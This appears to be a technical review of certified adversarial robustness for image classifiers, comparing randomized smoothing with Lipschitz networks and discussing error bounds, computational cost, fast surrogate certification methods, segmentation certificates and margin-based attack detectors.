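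Pretraining and extra data favour denoised smoothing on ImageNet, because an undefended BEiT-L is about 11 points more accurate than an ordinary network. The 2019 smoothing result doesn't have this advantage, because its ResNet-50 was trained only on the standard training set. That network also has about 25 million parameters, compared with LipNeXt's two billion. Training on generated images might help LipNeXt, but it raised the earlier BRONet's clean accuracy and its certified accuracy at 36/255 by only about 3 points each, and LipNeXt would need about 15 points to match smoothing at radius 1.

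The two best CIFAR-10 systems both depend on diffusion models. Denoised smoothing runs a diffusion model on every noisy copy of the input, and the largest LipNeXt was trained on images generated by such a model. It would therefore be misleading to describe only one of them as having extra help.

### Correcting for the error probability

In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues convert the measured accuracy into a rigorous lower bound that allows for the error probability α of each certificate. If the procedure certifies Y of m test images at some radius, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy on those images is at least

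(1/(1 − α)) · (Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)).

The first α is the largest expected share of false certificates. The other two terms allow for the chance that more certificates are false than expected, and they shrink as the number of test images grows.

With α = ρ = 0.001, the correction lowers a measured 37% on 500 images to 36%, and a measured 61% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images to 60.8%. It is about one point at most in these tables, smaller than the uncertainty from testing only 500 images.

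Smoothing can't bring the error rate to zero, so a user who needs an absolute guarantee has to choose a deterministic method. Hu and colleagues raise this objection even to error rates below 0.1%, and add that lowering the rate takes many more noisy copies. The second claim is overstated. When every copy gets the same label, the number of copies needed for a given radius is proportional to ln(1/α), so reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. If 99% of 100,000 copies agree, the same reduction lowers the radius from 2.29σ to about 2.27σ with no extra copies.

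### Running cost and abstention

In 2019, certifying one image by randomized smoothing took 100,000 passes and 110 seconds. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet test set would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card, which explains the small samples.

Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues ran their prediction procedure on the σ = 0.25 ImageNet model with different numbers of noisy copies of each image.

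| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

A prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the image and 15 seconds with 10,000. The extra copies reduced abstentions by 11 percentage points, of which 4 became correct answers and 7 became wrong ones. Using 100 copies therefore loses little accuracy on ordinary images.

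The prediction procedure may abstain on attacked images, even inside the certified radius. The theorem guarantees that the correct class keeps its majority everywhere inside that radius, but near the edge the majority may be tiny. Suppose 99% of the copies of an image return the correct class, and an attacker moves the image nine-tenths of the way to the edge of its certified ball. In the worst case, only 59% of the copies still return the correct class. If the rest go to one rival, the procedure needs at least 67 votes out of 100 to answer, so it would abstain about 93% of the time. With 1,000 copies, it would nearly always answer. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the correct class keeps a comfortable lead.

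A Lipschitz network gives its prediction and certified radius in one pass and never abstains. Smoothing takes 100,000 passes, but the difference in computation is less than 100,000-fold because a pass through a Lipschitz network with two billion parameters takes far more computation than a pass through a ResNet-50.

### Replacing the noisy copies

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to reduce the number of noisy copies, such as stopping early or using fewer for easy images. These methods still compute their confidence limits from real noisy copies, so they certify the original smoothed classifier. RRISE itself does the sampling in advance.

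1. For each training image, sample noisy copies and record how often the base classifier returns each class. Train a second network, the surrogate, to predict these shares from the unaltered image.
2. On separate calibration images, compare the surrogate's predicted top share with a lower confidence limit from real sampling. Choose an offset t large enough to cover nearly all the overestimates.
3. For a new image, take the surrogate's top share q from a single pass and report the radius σΦ⁻¹(q − t).

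Park and colleagues report certified accuracy within 0.84 points of ordinary sampling, using a method that replaces up to 10,000 noisy passes per image. After about 100,000 images, the computation saved equals the computation used for preparation. The offset t limits the radius because q can't exceed 1. If t were 0.02, for example, no image could have a radius above 2.05σ, compared with 3.8σ for sampling with 100,000 copies.

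They prove that, when q − t is above one half, the original smoothed classifier returns the surrogate's label everywhere within the reported radius. This guarantee holds with a stated probability, but it is weaker than the one in ordinary smoothing. Cohen and colleagues' procedure limits the chance of error for every image separately, whereas RRISE limits it for an image drawn at random from the same distribution as the calibration images, so its errors could all fall on one unusual kind of image. A total error of 0.1%, split evenly between the two sources of error in the proof, would need at least 1,999 calibration images. With exactly that many, the offset would be the largest overestimate among them.

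An attacked image is not a random draw from that distribution, which matters if the deployed system returns the surrogate's label. The surrogate is an ordinary network that takes an image without noise, so an attacker could search for a perturbation that makes it misclassify the image with high confidence. The original smoothed classifier would still give the right label, but the system would have to sample noisy copies to obtain it. RRISE therefore certifies the smoothed classifier with little computation but, on this argument, does not make the surrogate robust.

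Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*) avoids most passes on noisy images by approximating their effect. It treats all but the last layer of the network as linear near the image, which turns Gaussian noise on the pixels into roughly Gaussian noise on the class scores, and it treats the last layer's weights as uncertain. It then fits a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1, and samples from it. The method replaces the limit on p_A with a confidence limit on how often the top class wins in these samples.

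Lin and colleagues report that this cuts the computation per image by nearly a factor of ten on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and by a factor of up to 494 on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi 4. The confidence limit covers the error from drawing a finite number of Dirichlet samples, but not the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the true class frequencies under noise. A proof about the original smoothed classifier has to bound that difference too. The linear approximation is derived for small perturbations, whereas Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has an ℓ2 norm of about 14 on CIFAR-10 and 97 on ImageNet.

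Lin and colleagues present a theoretical justification for their certificates, but whether it amounts to such a proof is best treated as an open question. The certificates can be tested empirically, because a valid certificate for a smoothed classifier can't give a certified accuracy above that classifier's clean accuracy, which anyone can measure by sampling. Lin and colleagues say their method needs no training on noisy images, but smoothing a network without such training usually gives very low clean accuracy. If the method's certified accuracy is higher than the smoothed network's clean accuracy, its certificates apply to some other classifier.

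### Both certificates on one network

The comparisons above all use a different network for each certificate. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) applied both certificates to the same network. Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. The researchers measured the share of pixels that provably keep the correct label under attack, counting abstentions as errors.

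Researchers trained a Lipschitz network on photographs of pets at 128 × 128 pixels and certified it at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1. They then smoothed the same network, choosing the best of seven noise levels for each number of noisy copies. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 copies to certify more pixels than the Lipschitz bound did, and at that point it was about 2,000 times slower.

The result shows that the Lipschitz bound misses some robustness, since sampling eventually found more in the same network. The number of copies doesn't carry over directly to image classification, for two reasons. First, segmentation requires a statistical test on every pixel, and the tests are stricter because they must share one error allowance. Second, the Lipschitz certificate limits the change in the network's entire output, so an attacker has to divide a fixed budget among the pixels. If every pixel had a certified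 radius of 0.02, an attack of length 0.1 could flip at most 25 pixels, because the squared radii of the flipped pixels can't add up to more than 0.01. The smoothing method used for comparison certifies each pixel on its own, so it doesn't include this limit.

Massena and colleagues also compared a Lipschitz network with an unconstrained one trained on noise, using street scenes of 1024 × 1024 pixels.

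| Method | Noisy copies | Certified at 0.1 | Certified at 0.17 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | none | 81.8% | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| Smoothing | 60 | 53.5% | 38.9% | about 60 s |
| Smoothing | 80 | 83.1% | – | 62 s |
| Smoothing | 120 | – | 84.8% | 63 s |

Smoothing an unconstrained network needed only 80 noisy copies of each image to overtake the Lipschitz network's certified accuracy at radius 0.1, and 120 at radius 0.17. Much of its advantage therefore comes from the better base network rather than a tighter certificate. Doubling the copies from 60 to 120 added about three seconds, so most of the running time went on the statistical tests for a million pixels. The accuracy comparison is rough, because the smoothing results come from 100 images and the Lipschitz results from the whole test set.

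### Smoothing a Lipschitz network on purpose

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a hybrid by Delattre and colleagues that combines Lipschitz networks with randomized smoothing. The combination is attractive because, by a standard inequality, if a function has Lipschitz constant L and the noise has standard deviation σ, the function's values on noisy copies of an image have a standard deviation of at most Lσ, however many pixels the image has.

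In a network with L = 1, the gap between two class scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2. At σ = 0.25, the gap's standard deviation over noisy copies is therefore at most 0.35, and its average over 100 copies has a standard error of at most 0.035. The averaged scores still have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so dividing their average gap by √2 gives a certified radius with a standard error of at most 0.025. A vote over an ordinary network's labels discards the scores, so it needs far more copies to certify a large radius.

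A hybrid of this kind would save computation, but it probably wouldn't prevent the loss of accuracy, because the architecture would still limit the margins and the noise would still degrade the images. The inequality limits only how much the scores vary around their average. That average can be far from the score on the unaltered image, because the noise has a much larger ℓ2 norm than any certified radius.

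Sun and colleagues suggested an extension of dual smoothing that avoids the damage from noise, because the certified network that classifies the image receives it without noise. The extension still has the accuracy loss of the networks it chooses from.

### Which guarantee is worth its price

Hu and colleagues argue for Lipschitz networks because their certificates are deterministic and take one forward pass, so each decision can be certified as it happens. They also expect accuracy to keep improving with larger models. Their argument is strongest for small radii on CIFAR-10, where a Lipschitz network now loses only a few points of clean accuracy, and weakest on ImageNet, where the largest one trails a 2019 ResNet-50.

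Cohen and colleagues argue for smoothing because it reduces robustness to an ordinary learning problem. Anyone who can train a network to classify noisy images gets certificates for it, whatever its architecture. Later results on ImageNet support this argument, since better classifiers and denoisers raised accuracy without any change to the theorem. Smoothing takes a lot of computation, and whether that is practical depends on what the user wants certified. Someone who certifies a model once to measure its robustness can run 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and then use about 1,000 for each prediction, but 100,000 copies per frame is too many for a car that needs a certificate for every camera frame.

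Massena and colleagues, who work on Lipschitz networks, reach a similar view. They concede that their networks are less accurate than smoothed networks that use many copies or diffusion models, and recommend Lipschitz networks for systems that have to respond in real time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reject both trade-offs and propose leaving the classifier unchanged and refusing suspicious inputs. If a perturbation of length ε changes the label a network predicts, the altered image must lie within ε of a decision boundary, so its margin is at most √2·Lε, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. A detector that refuses every image with a margin at or below this bound therefore catches every successful attack of length up to ε.

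A Lipschitz network that refuses every image with a margin below √2·Lε loses accuracy because it refuses every image with a certified radius below ε. The share of unaltered images it answers correctly is therefore exactly its certified accuracy at ε. At radius 1, LipNeXt would answer 22.4% of ImageNet images correctly and refuse most of the rest.

To refuse fewer images, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues replace the global constant L with a local estimate. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, their detectors then rejected every successful attack tested, but only 62% to 82% of those rejections were guaranteed by a proof. The detectors still refuse many unaltered images at larger radii. At a radius of 0.5, one detector refused 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, or 32.2% when the classifier was adversarially trained.
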